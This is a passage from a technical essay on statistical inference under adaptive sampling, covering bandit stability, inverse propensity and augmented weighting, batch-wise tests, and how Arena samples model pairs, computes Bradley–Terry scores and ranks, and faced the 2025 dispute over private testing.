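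Here $W_t$ is the arm drawn at step $t$ and $\varepsilon_t$ is the difference between the outcome and the arm's true mean. Each $\varepsilon_t$ has mean zero given the past, and the accumulated variance of the second factor is $\sigma^2 n_{a,T}/n_a^{*}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one outcome. Under stability that variance converges to $\sigma^2$, so a central limit theorem for such sums applies. The first factor tends to 1, so it does not affect the limiting distribution.

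Khamaru and Zhang (2024), in *Inference with the Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm*, proved that UCB with the bonus above is stable even when arms tie, so the ordinary average and interval are valid in long experiments without reweighting. In their 5,000 simulations of two arms with identical means, the standardised average followed a bell curve closely under UCB, but not under epsilon-greedy with $\epsilon=0.1$. *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits* (2024) also concludes that one can build intervals from UCB data as if they were an independent sample, and it shows stability for experiments of finite length.

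UCB is stable because its bonus corrects imbalances. When two tied arms have about $n$ draws each, their averages differ by roughly $1/\sqrt n$ by chance, and the bonus is $\sqrt{2\log T}$ times that. An arm that falls behind in draws soon has a bonus large enough to outweigh its low average. But the correction strengthens very slowly as $T$ grows. For outcomes with a standard deviation of 1, a rough calculation puts the typical deviation from an even split at $1/\sqrt{\log T}$, which is 33% of an arm's fair share after 10,000 draws and still 27% after a million.

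Stability also doesn't guarantee precision. When two arms' means differ by half a standard deviation, Khamaru and Zhang's formula for the number of draws gives the worse arm only about 62 of the first 10,000. The interval for that arm's mean is valid but extends a quarter of a standard deviation either way.

Changes to the bonus that look minor can destroy stability. MOSS is a UCB variant that replaces $2\log T$ with $\log(T/(K n_a))$, or with zero if that is negative, where $K$ is the number of arms. This improves its worst-case regret by a factor of about $\sqrt{\log T}$. But late in the experiment, each tied arm has had a substantial fraction of $T/K$ draws, so the logarithm is no longer large and the bonus is too small to outweigh chance differences between the averages. Praharaj and Khamaru (2025), in *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms*, proved that MOSS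 and eight related policies are unstable when all arms are identical. In their simulations with two identical arms and 10,000 draws, the ordinary interval's coverage was well below its stated level under all nine policies.

Yan and Zhong (2026), in *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference*, repair Thompson sampling by multiplying the variance of its random values by a factor that grows with the length of the experiment. Arms tied for best then end up with equal shares of the draws, and ordinary intervals become valid. Inferior arms are drawn more often, with the extra draws roughly in proportion to the factor, but the factor may grow as slowly as the experimenter likes. Adding a bonus to the centre of each arm's distribution also works.

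So an evaluator can sometimes choose a policy that makes reweighting unnecessary. But UCB leaves no usable propensities, so anyone who later doubts that the experiment was long enough cannot use IPW instead. The stability proofs also assume that the policy updates after every draw. An evaluator who updates only between a few large batches, as clinical statisticians recommend for other reasons, again faces the problem of tied arms that Zhang and colleagues analysed.

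### What removing the bias costs

If the policy is not stable, the analyst has to correct the estimate instead. IPW removes the bias whenever the propensities are known and never zero, but in small experiments it can increase the overall error. In the short epsilon-greedy simulations by Nie and colleagues, its mean squared error, which combines bias and variance, was 2.4 to 4 times that of the naive average.

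They tried two alternatives. One draws the chosen arm twice at each step, gives the policy only the first result, and averages the second results. This average is unbiased under any policy and needs no propensities, but half the draws contribute nothing to the estimate. For the same total number of draws, its mean squared error under epsilon-greedy was 23% to 35% higher than the naive average's. The other method, which they preferred, maximises the likelihood of the outcomes given the sequence of arms the policy chose. It cut the mean squared error to between 52% and 94% of the naive average's. To use it, the analyst must know exactly how the policy chooses arms and add random noise to those choices during the experiment.

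A simpler improvement on IPW is to subtract a prediction first. Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) replaces each term of the IPW average with

$$\hat\Gamma_t(w)=\hat m_t(w)+\frac{\mathbf 1\{W_t=w\}}{e_t(w)}\bigl(Y_t-\hat m_t(w)\bigr).$$

As before, $e_t(w)$ is the propensity of arm $w$ and $Y_t$ is the outcome. The new term, $\hat m_t(w)$, predicts the arm's mean from earlier data, for example by using its average so far. A step that draws another arm now contributes this prediction instead of zero. A step that draws arm $w$ contributes the prediction plus a correction, which is the prediction error $Y_t - \hat m_t(w)$ divided by $e_t(w)$. Given the earlier data, the expected correction is the arm's true mean minus the prediction, so a poor prediction causes no bias.

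A good prediction gives an AIPW term a much lower variance than an IPW term. If a model succeeds 90% of the time and has a propensity of 0.1, an IPW term has a variance of 8.19. The AIPW term has a variance of 0.9 with a perfect prediction and 1.26 with a quite inaccurate prediction of 0.7. The reduction is smaller for a model that succeeds half the time at the same propensity, where a perfect prediction lowers the variance from 4.75 to 2.5.

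Like IPW, AIPW needs known, non-zero propensities. Also as with IPW, when a tie between arms keeps the propensities from settling, the variance depends on chance results early in the experiment, and the standardised estimate may not be normally distributed.

### Weights that steady the variance

Hadad and colleagues deal with this by averaging the AIPW terms unequally:

$$\hat Q^{h}(w)=\frac{\sum_t h_t(w)\,\hat\Gamma_t(w)}{\sum_t h_t(w)} .$$

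Given the past, and with a good prediction, $\hat\Gamma_t$ has a variance of about $\sigma^2/e_t$, so the numerator accumulates a variance of $\sigma^2\sum_t h_t^2/e_t$. For the standardised estimate to be normal, this total must not vary by chance. The easiest way to ensure this is to set $h_t=\sqrt{e_t/T}$. Every step then adds $\sigma^2/T$, whatever the propensity, and the total is always $\sigma^2$.

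Square-root weights fall between two familiar choices. Equal weights give plain AIPW, which is unbiased but has high variance. Weights proportional to $e_t$ cancel the division by the propensity and give nearly the naive average, which has low variance but is unreliable when arms are tied. The square root gives up a little of each advantage. The estimate has a small bias because the sum of the weights is random, but this bias vanishes as the experiment gets longer.

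The table gives the variance of an arm's estimated mean in the two-stage trial described earlier, where the arm has a propensity of 0.5 in the first half and either 0.9 or 0.1 in the second. Variances are in units of $\sigma^2/T$. Those for the naive average use the ordinary formula, and those for AIPW assume accurate predictions.

| Propensity in the second half | Naive average | Plain AIPW | AIPW with square-root weights |
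|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 1.46 |
| 0.1 | 3.33 | 6.00 | 3.82 |

After an unlucky start, the interval with square-root weights is 7% wider than the naive one, and the plain AIPW interval is 34% wider. All three have nearly the same width after a lucky start.

For the interval itself, Hadad and colleagues estimate the variance by

$$\hat V=\frac{\sum_t h_t^2\,(\hat\Gamma_t-\hat Q^{h})^2}{\bigl(\sum_t h_t\bigr)^2}$$

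and go 1.96 times its square root either way. To compare two arms, they subtract one estimate from the other and add the two variances.

They also propose a more precise scheme for Thompson sampling. It treats the total of $h_t^2/e_t$ as a fixed budget and spends a fraction $\lambda_t$ of what remains at each step:

$$\frac{h_t^2}{e_t}=\Bigl(1-\sum_{s<t}\frac{h_s^2}{e_s}\Bigr)\lambda_t .$$

Setting $\lambda_t=1/(T-t+1)$ spreads the budget evenly and gives the square-root weights. The alternative, two-point allocation, stays close to that rate while the arm looks best. If the arm looks inferior, it uses more of the budget early, before the propensity falls and the inverse weights become very large.

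The analyst must know the propensities exactly. The propensities can shrink over time but must stay above a constant times $t^{-\alpha}$ for some $\alpha$ below 1. They do not have to converge, provided that the predictions converge to the true mean. The length of the experiment must be fixed in advance.

Hadad and colleagues tested the method on three arms, with outcomes uniformly distributed within 1 of each arm's mean. The true means were 1, 1 and 1 in the first setting; 1, 1.1 and 1.2 in the second; and 1, 1.5 and 2 in the third. Thompson sampling chose the arms for up to 100,000 steps, with a minimum propensity of $\tfrac13t^{-0.7}$ at step $t$. The researchers repeated each setting 100,000 times.

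The naive intervals contained the true value far too rarely when the gaps between arms were small or absent. Plain AIPW produced wide intervals for rarely drawn arms, and with three equal arms its standardised estimates were far from normal. Both weighting schemes gave roughly correct coverage, and two-point allocation gave narrower intervals. This was true even for the worst arm in the setting with the largest gaps, although that arm received only about 50 of the 100,000 draws. The naive average often had the smaller error as a point estimate, though, especially when the gaps were large. Confidence sequences around the naive average also covered reliably and let the experimenter stop at any time, but they were often wider.

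### Comparing within batches

If the policy changes only between batches, there is a way to avoid propensities altogether. Within a batch the sampling probabilities are constant, so the batch is an ordinary randomised experiment, however strangely the policy chose its split. Zhang and colleagues therefore compute the difference $\hat\Delta_b$ between two arms' averages separately in each batch $b$, standardise it there, and combine the results:

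$$Z=\frac{1}{\sqrt B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sqrt{\frac{N_{1b}N_{0b}}{n\sigma^2}}\;\bigl(\hat\Delta_b-\Delta\bigr).$$

Here $B$ is the number of batches, $n$ is the number of draws in each batch, $N_{1b}$ and $N_{0b}$ are the numbers of draws from the two arms in batch $b$, and $\Delta$ is the true difference between the arms. For large batches, $Z$ approximately follows the standard normal distribution whether or not $\Delta$ is zero. The test based on $Z$ is the combination test from clinical trials with equal weights on the stages. The values of $\Delta$ that keep $Z$ between −1.96 and 1.96 form a 95% confidence interval.

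The formula uses only counts, so it works even if nobody logged the propensities. The policy must still have drawn both arms at random in every batch, with propensities that do not shrink too fast as batches grow. Small batches can leave an arm with no draws, which makes it impossible to compare the arms within that batch. In a batch of 25 draws, an arm with a propensity of 0.1 has a 7% chance of getting none.

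How much precision this loses depends on how the splits vary. If the first of 25 batches is even and the other 24 all split 90 to 10 towards the same arm, the method needs about 8% more draws than the naive formula implies. If each arm instead gets 90% of the draws in half the batches, it needs nearly three times as many. The pooled data then look evenly split, but most of the precision that split seems to offer comes from comparing one batch with another.

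A time trend distorts those same cross-batch comparisons, as in the clinical example with two waves of patients. Zhang and colleagues' method is unaffected as long as the gap between the arms stays constant, but the guarantee for Hadad and colleagues' weights assumes that nothing drifts.

Zhang and colleagues compared the methods in simulations with batches of 25 and propensities between 0.1 and 0.9. Up to about 300 total draws, their batch method kept the false positive rate closer to the intended 5% than weighted AIPW did. From 500 draws onwards, weighted AIPW was also reliable, and it had slightly more power when conditions were constant. When outcomes drifted, the batch method could have much more power than the others.

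### Decorrelation

Yash Deshpande, Lester Mackey and colleagues took a different route in *Accurate Inference for Adaptive Linear Models* (2018). Their method, W-decorrelation, corrects the naive average with weights that depend only on how often the policy had already drawn the arm. For a bandit, as Hadad and colleagues write it, the estimate is

$$\hat Q^{WD}=\bar Y+\sum_{t:\,W_t=w}a_t\,(Y_t-\bar Y),\qquad a_t=\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\Bigl(\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\Bigr)^{N_{t-1}},$$

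where $\bar Y$ is the arm's naive average, $N_{t-1}$ is its number of earlier draws and $\lambda$ is a tuning constant (unrelated to the $\lambda_t$ above).

The weights shrink geometrically from one draw of the arm to the next. Once the arm has had many more than $\lambda$ draws, they add up to almost 1, the naive average cancels out, and the estimate is a weighted average dominated by the early draws. Its variance is then about $\sigma^2/(2\lambda+1)$, no matter how many draws follow. This constant variance makes the estimate normal, but it also stops the interval from narrowing as draws accumulate. With $\lambda=50$, the estimate from 10,000 draws is about as precise as a naive average of 101 draws, and its interval is about ten times as wide as the naive interval from all 10,000.

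The formula's main attraction is that it contains no propensities. However, the theory requires the policy to keep drawing every arm often enough, and the analyst has to choose $\lambda$ to suit the arm that might be drawn least. In Hadad and colleagues' simulations, decorrelation reached the right coverage but had much higher variance than two-point allocation. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that it controlled false positives but had very little power.

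### When the outcome model is wrong

So far each arm has had its own mean, with no need for a model connecting the arms, but rankings usually require one. In *Contextual Online Uncertainty-Aware Preference Learning for Human Feedback*, Lu, Lee and colleagues (2025) study a policy that compares pairs of language models, starting with epsilon-greedy and later exploiting what it has learnt. They prove that the estimated scores are asymptotically normal, assuming a Bradley–Terry model with prompt-dependent scores is correct.

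Without that assumption, the policy and the fitted model can keep changing in response to each other. In the earlier cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. Suppose an evaluator fits Bradley–Terry scores to each large batch and gives most of the next batch to the top two models. If the first batch has extra battles between A and B, the fit ranks A first and C second. Extra battles between A and C then put C first and B second. Extra battles between B and C put B first and A second, so the next batch has extra battles between A and B again. The sequence repeats, with a new leader after every batch, even though preferences stay the same.

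This is the failure to settle that Guo and Xu warned about. Their 2025 version puts the propensities into the equation that defines the fitted parameters. As Sargent and colleagues present it, the analyst finds the parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{\pi_t(A_t)}\;g(X_t,A_t,Y_t;\theta)=0 ,$$

where $A_t$ is the chosen pair, $\pi_t(A_t)$ its propensity, $X_t$ the prompt and $Y_t$ the result. For Bradley–Terry, $g$ measures how far the result departs from the predicted win probability, and the unweighted version of the equation is the usual fit. With the weights, every pair counts equally in expectation, so all three models in the example get the same score.

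Weighting gives the estimate a fixed target, but it can't make the policy settle. If the evaluator in the example chose the top two from the weighted scores, the pair would vary by chance from batch to batch, and the accuracy of the estimate would depend on which pairs were chosen. Guo and Xu therefore combine the weights with policies designed to settle even when the model is wrong.

An evaluator who wants only the win rate of one pair can avoid the outcome model by treating each pair as an arm and using Hadad and colleagues' weights. But fifty chatbots make 1,225 pairs, and few would get enough battles for a useful interval.

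## How Arena chooses pairs of models and computes their scores

Arena has many pairs of models to compare. University researchers launched the site as Chatbot Arena in 2023, and it later became LMArena and then Arena. By January 2024 it had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 visitors on more than 50 models. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* (2025) put the totals at over three million votes and 400 models.

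*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of rising standards among Arena voters, explains that the platform picks the two models for each battle. Arena's software can therefore log the propensity of every pair it shows, meaning the probability of choosing that pair, whereas most websites that collect opinions have no comparable record.

### The win matrix and the scores

Chiang and colleagues estimate two quantities from the votes. One is the win matrix, which gives, for every pair of models, the probability that voters prefer one to the other. They treat each pair as an arm and apply plain inverse propensity weighting (IPW). Their confidence intervals rely on a normal approximation, which requires each pair's probability of being sampled to stay above a positive minimum and converge to a limit.

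They also estimate a Bradley–Terry score for each model, choosing the scores that minimise

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{\pi(A_t)}\;\ell\bigl(Y_t,\,p_{A_t}(\beta)\bigr).$$

Here $A_t$ is the pair shown in battle $t$, $\pi(A_t)$ is its propensity, and $Y_t$ is 1 if a designated model of the pair wins and 0 if it loses. The scores predict that this model wins with probability $p_{A_t}(\beta)$, and the loss $\ell$ is the negative logarithm of the probability predicted for the actual result. The propensity has no time index, so the formula describes a platform with fixed sampling probabilities, but the rule that Chiang and colleagues propose changes them after every vote.

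Leaderboards usually rescale the scores to the scale used for chess ratings, where one unit of $\beta$ is about 174 points. A model that leads another by 100 points has a 64% chance of beating it.

For the margins of error, Chiang and colleagues chose "sandwich" intervals, which get their name from the formula

$$\hat V=\hat H^{-1}\hat M\hat H^{-1}.$$

$\hat H$ measures how sharply the total loss curves around its minimum, and $\hat M$ measures how much the gradients of the loss vary from vote to vote. If Bradley–Terry is true and the votes are unweighted, the two matrices are nearly equal and the formula reduces to the textbook $\hat H^{-1}$. If Bradley–Terry is wrong or the votes are weighted, the matrices differ, but the sandwich still correctly estimates the noise in the scores. It doesn't change the centre of the interval, so if the fit converges to the wrong scores, the interval does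 too.

### The 2024 sampling rule

Chiang and colleagues wanted to show the pairs whose intervals would shrink most with one more vote. Their rule draws pair $a$ with probability

$$\pi_t(a)\;\propto\;\sqrt{\frac{\hat\Sigma_{a}}{n_a}}-\sqrt{\frac{\hat\Sigma_{a}}{n_a+1}} ,$$

where $n_a$ is the number of battles the pair has had and $\hat\Sigma_a$ is the estimated variance of its weighted votes. For a given variance, this difference falls roughly as $n_a^{-3/2}$, so a pair with twice as many battles is only about 35% as likely to come up.

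This makes sampling much more even than under Thompson sampling. The rule doesn't favour pairs because one model is ahead, and it quickly returns to neglected pairs. By a rough calculation from the printed formula, each pair's long-run share of battles is proportional to the sixth root of its entry in the win matrix. A pair with an entry of 10% would get about three-quarters as many battles as an evenly matched pair. The propensities should therefore settle close to uniform, which is what the normal approximation requires.

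To measure how many votes the active rule saves, Chiang and colleagues fitted Bradley–Terry scores to 213,576 real votes and then simulated new votes from those scores. The active rule needed 4,400 votes to estimate the win matrix to a precision of 0.2, 35% fewer than the 6,800 needed with random sampling. To estimate the scores to a precision of 0.3, it needed 16,400 votes, 5% fewer than the 17,200 needed with random sampling.

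The adaptive rule probably saves battles on the win matrix mostly by spreading them more evenly across pairs. With about fifty models, 6,800 random battles average between five and six per pair, but roughly 100 of the 1,225 pairs get two or fewer. Giving those pairs more battles improves the win matrix a lot at first. It improves the scores less, because a Bradley–Terry fit also compares two models using their battles with other models.

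### Was coverage tested under the active rule?

The 2024 paper does not report such a test. Its experiment on the active rule measured only interval widths. The votes in that experiment came from a Bradley–Terry model, so it could not have revealed problems with misspecification either.

Chiang and colleagues measured the intervals' coverage in a separate simulation. They drew random scores for the models, generated votes, and checked over 20 trials how often the intervals contained the true scores. Coverage centred on the intended level regardless of how many models they included. The description of this simulation does not mention active sampling.

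That result is reassuring but imprecise, because an interval with a true coverage of 85% has about an 18% chance of containing the true score in at least 19 of 20 trials. Averaging over many models makes the check more precise, though the models' errors are related because they share battles. The simulated scores were all between 0 and 1, so no model could beat another more than 73% of the time. But among the real votes that the researchers had experts recheck, visitors preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13b 81% of the time.

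They also replayed the real votes and found that their intervals always contained the scores from the full dataset. But those intervals were made wide to cover all models at once, and the full-data scores are also estimates from the same votes. In 2026, Sargent and colleagues used simulations to measure coverage under the active rule.

### What Arena has changed since

Arena soon adopted a sampling policy with other aims. In 2025 LMArena explained that it showed the best models and new models more often, because visitors wanted access to them and new models needed votes quickly. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticised the resulting differences between companies. Favouring the best models makes sampling depend on earlier results, so this policy is also adaptive. It resembles a bandit algorithm more than the 2024 rule does.

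According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site computed its intervals with the bootstrap until July 2025, despite the choice of the sandwich in the 2024 paper. It then switched to a closed-form calculation based on the same large-sample theory as the sandwich, and found that the results closely matched the bootstrap's. It also began to weight each battle in inverse proportion to how often its two models are matched. The intervals widened and the leaderboard had more ties, as expected when a few battles between rarely matched models count for more.

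LMArena has made the code public as Arena-Rank, a package more than 30 times faster than the old code. The example in the announcement loads three columns of data, two for the models' names and one for the winner. It has no propensity column, so any weights have to be computed from counts.

Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (updated 30 April 2026), states that sampling of public models is "typically uniform", but that new or leading models may be sampled more often. Every battle includes at least one publicly available model, and at least 20% of battles are between two such models. Arena may also retire models. According to the policy, the reweighting keeps scores unbiased "no matter how the sampling probabilities are set".

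### From scores to ranks

Arena now publishes each model's raw rank along with a "rank spread", its version of a rank set. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose upper limits exceed its lower limit.

The package page of LMArena's *Arena-Rank* illustrates this with a sample top ten. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads with an interval from 1,118 to 1,131, above all the others, so its spread is only rank 1. An earlier preview of the same model is second, with an interval from 1,082 to 1,114. Only the leader's interval lies entirely above it, and five of the other nine models have upper limits over 1,082, so its spread among these ten is 2 to 6. Spreads can be far wider. Sargent and colleagues report that in October 2026 the leader of Arena's mathematics leaderboard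 had a rank set from 1 to 29.

The printed intervals extend 1.96 standard errors either way, so each has 95% coverage on its own. But a rank depends on all the scores at once, which is why Chiang and colleagues wrote that a ranking technically requires wider, simultaneous intervals. Requiring two models' intervals not to overlap is stricter than an ordinary 5% test, which partly makes up for the narrower intervals but may not be enough when many models are close. If 101 models were exactly equal, with independent and equally precise scores, any given model would wrongly rank below at least one other about 10% of the time.

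Ties between models also make some other rank intervals unreliable. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) simulated benchmarks on which some models were equally good. Bootstrap rank intervals had 66% coverage, while intervals from their own method had 98%. Their method tests each model against every other, corrects for the number of tests, and counts the significant differences.

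### When weights are unnecessary

If Bradley–Terry is exactly right, an analyst can ignore how the platform chose its pairs. The probability of the whole record of battles is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_t(A_t)\;\times\;\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(Y_t\mid A_t;\beta).$$

The first product contains the platform's choices. They may depend on every earlier vote, but given those votes, they don't depend on the unknown scores $\beta$. The scores that maximise the second product therefore also maximise the whole expression, whether or not the propensities were recorded. Weighting would only make the estimates noisier.

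If the platform uses the prompt to pick the models, the argument fails unless the statistical model includes the prompts. For example, if the platform mostly shows two coding specialists when someone asks for code, their win probabilities in the second product depend on which prompts the platform selected for that pair. Even when the argument holds, the estimates may not be normally distributed, and adaptive sampling still causes small-sample bias.

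### How uneven sampling reorders three models

If the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, the choice of pairs can change the scores a lot. In the earlier cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If each win rate is instead 60%, equal sampling again gives all three models the same score.

Now let A meet B eight times as often as each of the other two pairs meets. By symmetry, the fit puts C at 0, A at some score $x$ and B at $-x$. For every nine battles that A plays, eight are against B and one is against C, and the fit matches A's predicted wins to its actual wins:

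$$\frac{8}{1+e^{-2x}}+\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}=8\times0.6+0.4=5.2 .$$

The solution is $x\approx0.166$, or 29 points. A now scores 29 points above C, and B scores 29 points below C, although C beats A in 60% of their battles. More votes narrow the confidence interval without correcting this error. After 10,000 battles, the 95% sandwich interval for A's lead over C runs from about 13 to 45 points, which excludes the lead of zero under equal pair weights.

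| Battles A–B : B–C : C–A | Weights | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 : 1 : 1 | None | +29 | −29 | 0 |
| 8 : 1 : 1 | Inverse to each pair's frequency | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 : 1 : 0 | Any | +70 | 0 | −70 |

In the third row, weighting corrects the scores completely. In the last row, A and C are never compared, and the scores match both observed win rates exactly, so changing the weights has no effect. A scores 141 points above C, even though C would usually beat A.

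This last case occurs on Arena. A retired model is never compared with models that arrive later, and under the current policy two unreleased models are never compared with each other. For those pairs, the ranking relies entirely on the Bradley–Terry model.

Real preferences surely don't fit Bradley–Terry exactly, but outright cycles may be rare. In *UNICBE*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) found 81 in more than 1.7 million Arena votes on 129 models, after leaving out pairs with fewer than 50 comparisons. The 129 models form almost 350,000 triplets, though many lacked enough votes. Noise alone also creates some cycles, and three equally good models will appear to form one in a quarter of all samples. Even if cycles are rare, that would not show that Bradley–Terry is right, because milder departures from it also make the scores depend on how often each pair is compared.

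### Observed frequencies or recorded propensities?

A platform can weight a battle by the propensity it recorded beforehand or by how often the pair turned up in the end. These are different methods. Replace the propensity in the IPW formula with the pair's observed share of the $T$ battles, $n_a/T$, and the estimate becomes

$$\frac1T\times\frac{T}{n_a}\times(\text{wins})=\frac{\text{wins}}{n_a},$$

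which is the naive average for that pair. The natural reading of Arena's reweighting is that it works this way. It gives every pair that has met the same influence on the scores, but leaves any bias within a pair's own win rate. With hundreds of battles per pair, that bias is usually small.

Observed frequencies also give more precise estimates when conditions are constant. If a pair has a propensity of 1% and a win rate of 60%, then after 10,000 battles on the platform, the IPW estimate based on the recorded propensity has a standard error of 7.7 percentage points. Using the observed frequency instead gives the naive average of the pair's 100 or so battles, which has a standard error of 4.9 points. Plain IPW would need about two and a half times as many battles to match that precision, because its estimate also varies with the number of times the pair happens to appear.

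Weighting by recorded propensities is better than weighting by overall frequency when both the sampling and the voters change. Suppose a pair has a propensity of 10% in its first month, while both models are new, and 2% in its second. Model A wins 50% of the battles in the first month and 60% in the second, because voters are asking different questions. If total traffic is the same in both months, weighting by overall frequency gives about 52%, since most of the battles took place in the first month. Weighting by the recorded propensities gives 55%, the average over the two months.

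Logging the propensities and using AIPW would be a good compromise, because it keeps the protection they provide and recovers much of the lost precision. Without a log, the analyst can at least count frequencies separately for each month.

Arena's claim of unbiasedness therefore requires that every pair of models has some chance of being compared, and that the weights match the sampling, including its changes over time if the voters change too. Even with perfect weights, the scores are only approximately unbiased, in large samples. The IPW win matrix is exactly unbiased, but converting win rates into scores involves logarithms, which can introduce bias in finite samples. For example, if a model wins all its battles, an unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit gives it an infinite score.

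The 2024 paper also defines a score that doesn't rely on the Bradley–Terry assumption. This score is an average of log-odds taken from the win matrix, and it too needs an estimate for every pair.

### What pair weights do not fix

Weighting the pairs of models does not change the mix of voters and prompts. Chiang and colleagues expected their visitors to be mostly hobbyists and researchers, and 77% of the early conversations were in English.

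The mix of prompts can greatly affect the gap between two models' scores. Chiang and colleagues had a language model judge GPT-4 against Llama-2-70b-chat on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on Python game programming and 53% on movie recommendations. If programming made up 10% of the prompts and movie recommendations made up the rest, GPT-4 would lead by about 54 points. If programming made up 30%, it would lead by 118, with no change in either model.

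Arena's traffic shifted like this in May 2026, when Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats with one model that it had turned into battles between two. These battles have longer and harder prompts, and more of them involve coding. Their votes also had two new biases, towards the answer on the left and towards models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry fit. These terms can correct biases in the votes, but they don't determine how many coding prompts the target should contain.

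A model can also change while its name stays the same. Arena marks a model tested before its release as "preliminary" until enough new votes come in. In July 2026, Arena recalculated the scores of Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. Restricting votes by date is sensible when a model or its setup has changed, because no weighting of the earlier votes can show how people would have judged the new version.

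The target also depends on which models are in the pool. Suppose an exact copy of B joins the three-model cycle and all six pairs are weighted equally. A now has two opponents it usually beats, and C has two it usually loses to. A's score rises to about +17 points and C's falls to about −17, although no model has changed. A company that enters several similar models can therefore move its rivals' scores, even if none of its own models does unusually well.

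Publishing separate scores easily deals with some of this. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that Arena's data include the time, language and task of each vote. An analyst can therefore hold the mix of languages and tasks constant when comparing months. This doesn't correct for changes in the voters themselves. If they become more demanding over time, an analyst can detect that only from repeated votes on models that haven't changed.

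### Uniform sampling or adaptive sampling?

Yuan and colleagues argue for sampling as evenly as possible across models and questions. Each battle shifts a model's score up or down, depending on the opponent and the question, and these shifts cancel over all possible battles. They prove that sampling evenly minimises the error that remains when only some battles are sampled. Their method, UniCBE, sharply lowers the priority of any combination it has already used. By default, each comparison of a pair halves one of the factors in that pair's priority. Other factors raise the priority of pairs with uncertain win rates and models with few comparisons.

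They tested UniCBE on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions, drawing 15 models at a time from a set of 20 and using GPT-4o as the judge. UniCBE reached the same accuracy as random sampling with over 17% fewer comparisons, and over 50% fewer when new models kept joining. Arena's 2024 rule came second, ahead of random sampling, but that advantage disappeared when GPT-3.5-turbo was the judge, which is consistent with the rule being close to uniform.

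UniCBE is less convenient for inference. By default it always selects the combination with the highest priority, so that combination has a true propensity of 1 and all others have 0. But its formula for the win rates divides by the priorities as if they were propensities, so the estimate is not unbiased, although Yuan and colleagues describe it that way. Drawing combinations at random according to the priorities would fix this, but performance dropped significantly when they tried it. An evenly spread sample can still support ordinary intervals, as UCB does, but their experiments measured accuracy, not coverage.

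The opposite approach is to trust the Bradley–Terry model and choose the battles that are most informative under it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fewer Battles, More Gain*, do this with Fisher information, which measures how precisely the data determine the scores. They use two criteria from the theory of experimental design. A-optimality minimises the total variance of the scores. D-optimality maximises the determinant of the information matrix, which shrinks the joint uncertainty about all the scores. One more battle between models $i$ and $j$ multiplies that determinant by

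$$1+p(1-p)\,v_{ij},$$

where $p$ is the predicted win probability and $v_{ij}$ is the current variance of the difference between the two scores. The best battles are therefore close contests between models whose gap is still uncertain. For the same $v_{ij}$, an even match adds 2.8 times as much as one with a 90% favourite.

Liu and colleagues report that their method is more efficient and reliable than existing methods on both simulated and real data. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) found that active sampling needed about 27% fewer samples than random sampling to decide which of two models was better. The reduction was greatest when the models were close.

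So adaptive rules can save votes, but a platform that then weights all pairs equally may lose the savings again. Suppose the three models really are equal and there are 10,000 battles. The 95% margin of error for the gap between A and B is then:

| Sampling and weights | Margin for A–B |
|---|---|
| All pairs equally often | ±10 points |
| A–B eight times as often, unweighted | ±7 points |
| A–B eight times as often, weighted | ±11 points |

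The extra battles between A and B help only if the analyst trusts the Bradley–Terry model enough to leave out the weights. With weights, even the interval for the score gap between A and B is wider than under uniform sampling, because that gap also depends on both models' few battles with C.

Near-uniform sampling seems the better default for a public leaderboard whose operators promise to treat pairs equally. It makes sense to give a new model extra battles so that it can catch up with models that already have thousands. Giving the leaders extra battles mainly benefits visitors, who get to use better chatbots, and is harder to justify statistically unless the leaderboard's main purpose is to separate the top few models.

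## The 2025 dispute over private testing on Arena

Weighting the battles correctly does not help if a company tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best score. In April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that large companies were doing this on Arena. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this competing interest.

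### Finding the hidden models

Arena let companies test unreleased models under invented names and left those battles out of its public data. To find the hidden models, the researchers collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the models who had made them. The questions did not distort the scores, because Arena discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity. Models sometimes misidentify their maker, so the counts are approximate. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for image tasks. Google had ten on the main leaderboard. The researchers found no private variants from academic labs.

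They also found that Arena showed some companies' models far more often than others'. On their busiest days, one Google model and one OpenAI model each appeared in 34% of the sampled battles, while the highest daily rate for any model from the nonprofit Allen AI was 3.4%. Each figure is the maximum of many noisy daily rates, so it probably overstates the model's underlying rate, but a standard error of four or five percentage points cannot explain a tenfold difference.

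Of 243 public models, 205 averaged ten battles or fewer over seven weeks in March and April 2025, although Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. The share with so few battles was 80% among proprietary models and almost 90% among open ones. The researchers simulated four models whose prompts gradually shifted from one task to another. Removing one model halfway through changed the ranking of all four, because its old results no longer reflected the current prompts.

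More battles also give a company more prompts to learn from. The researchers trained three versions of a small model with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate against Llama-3.1-8B from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that this test used 500 fixed prompts and an LLM judge instead of human votes.

### The best of N noisy scores

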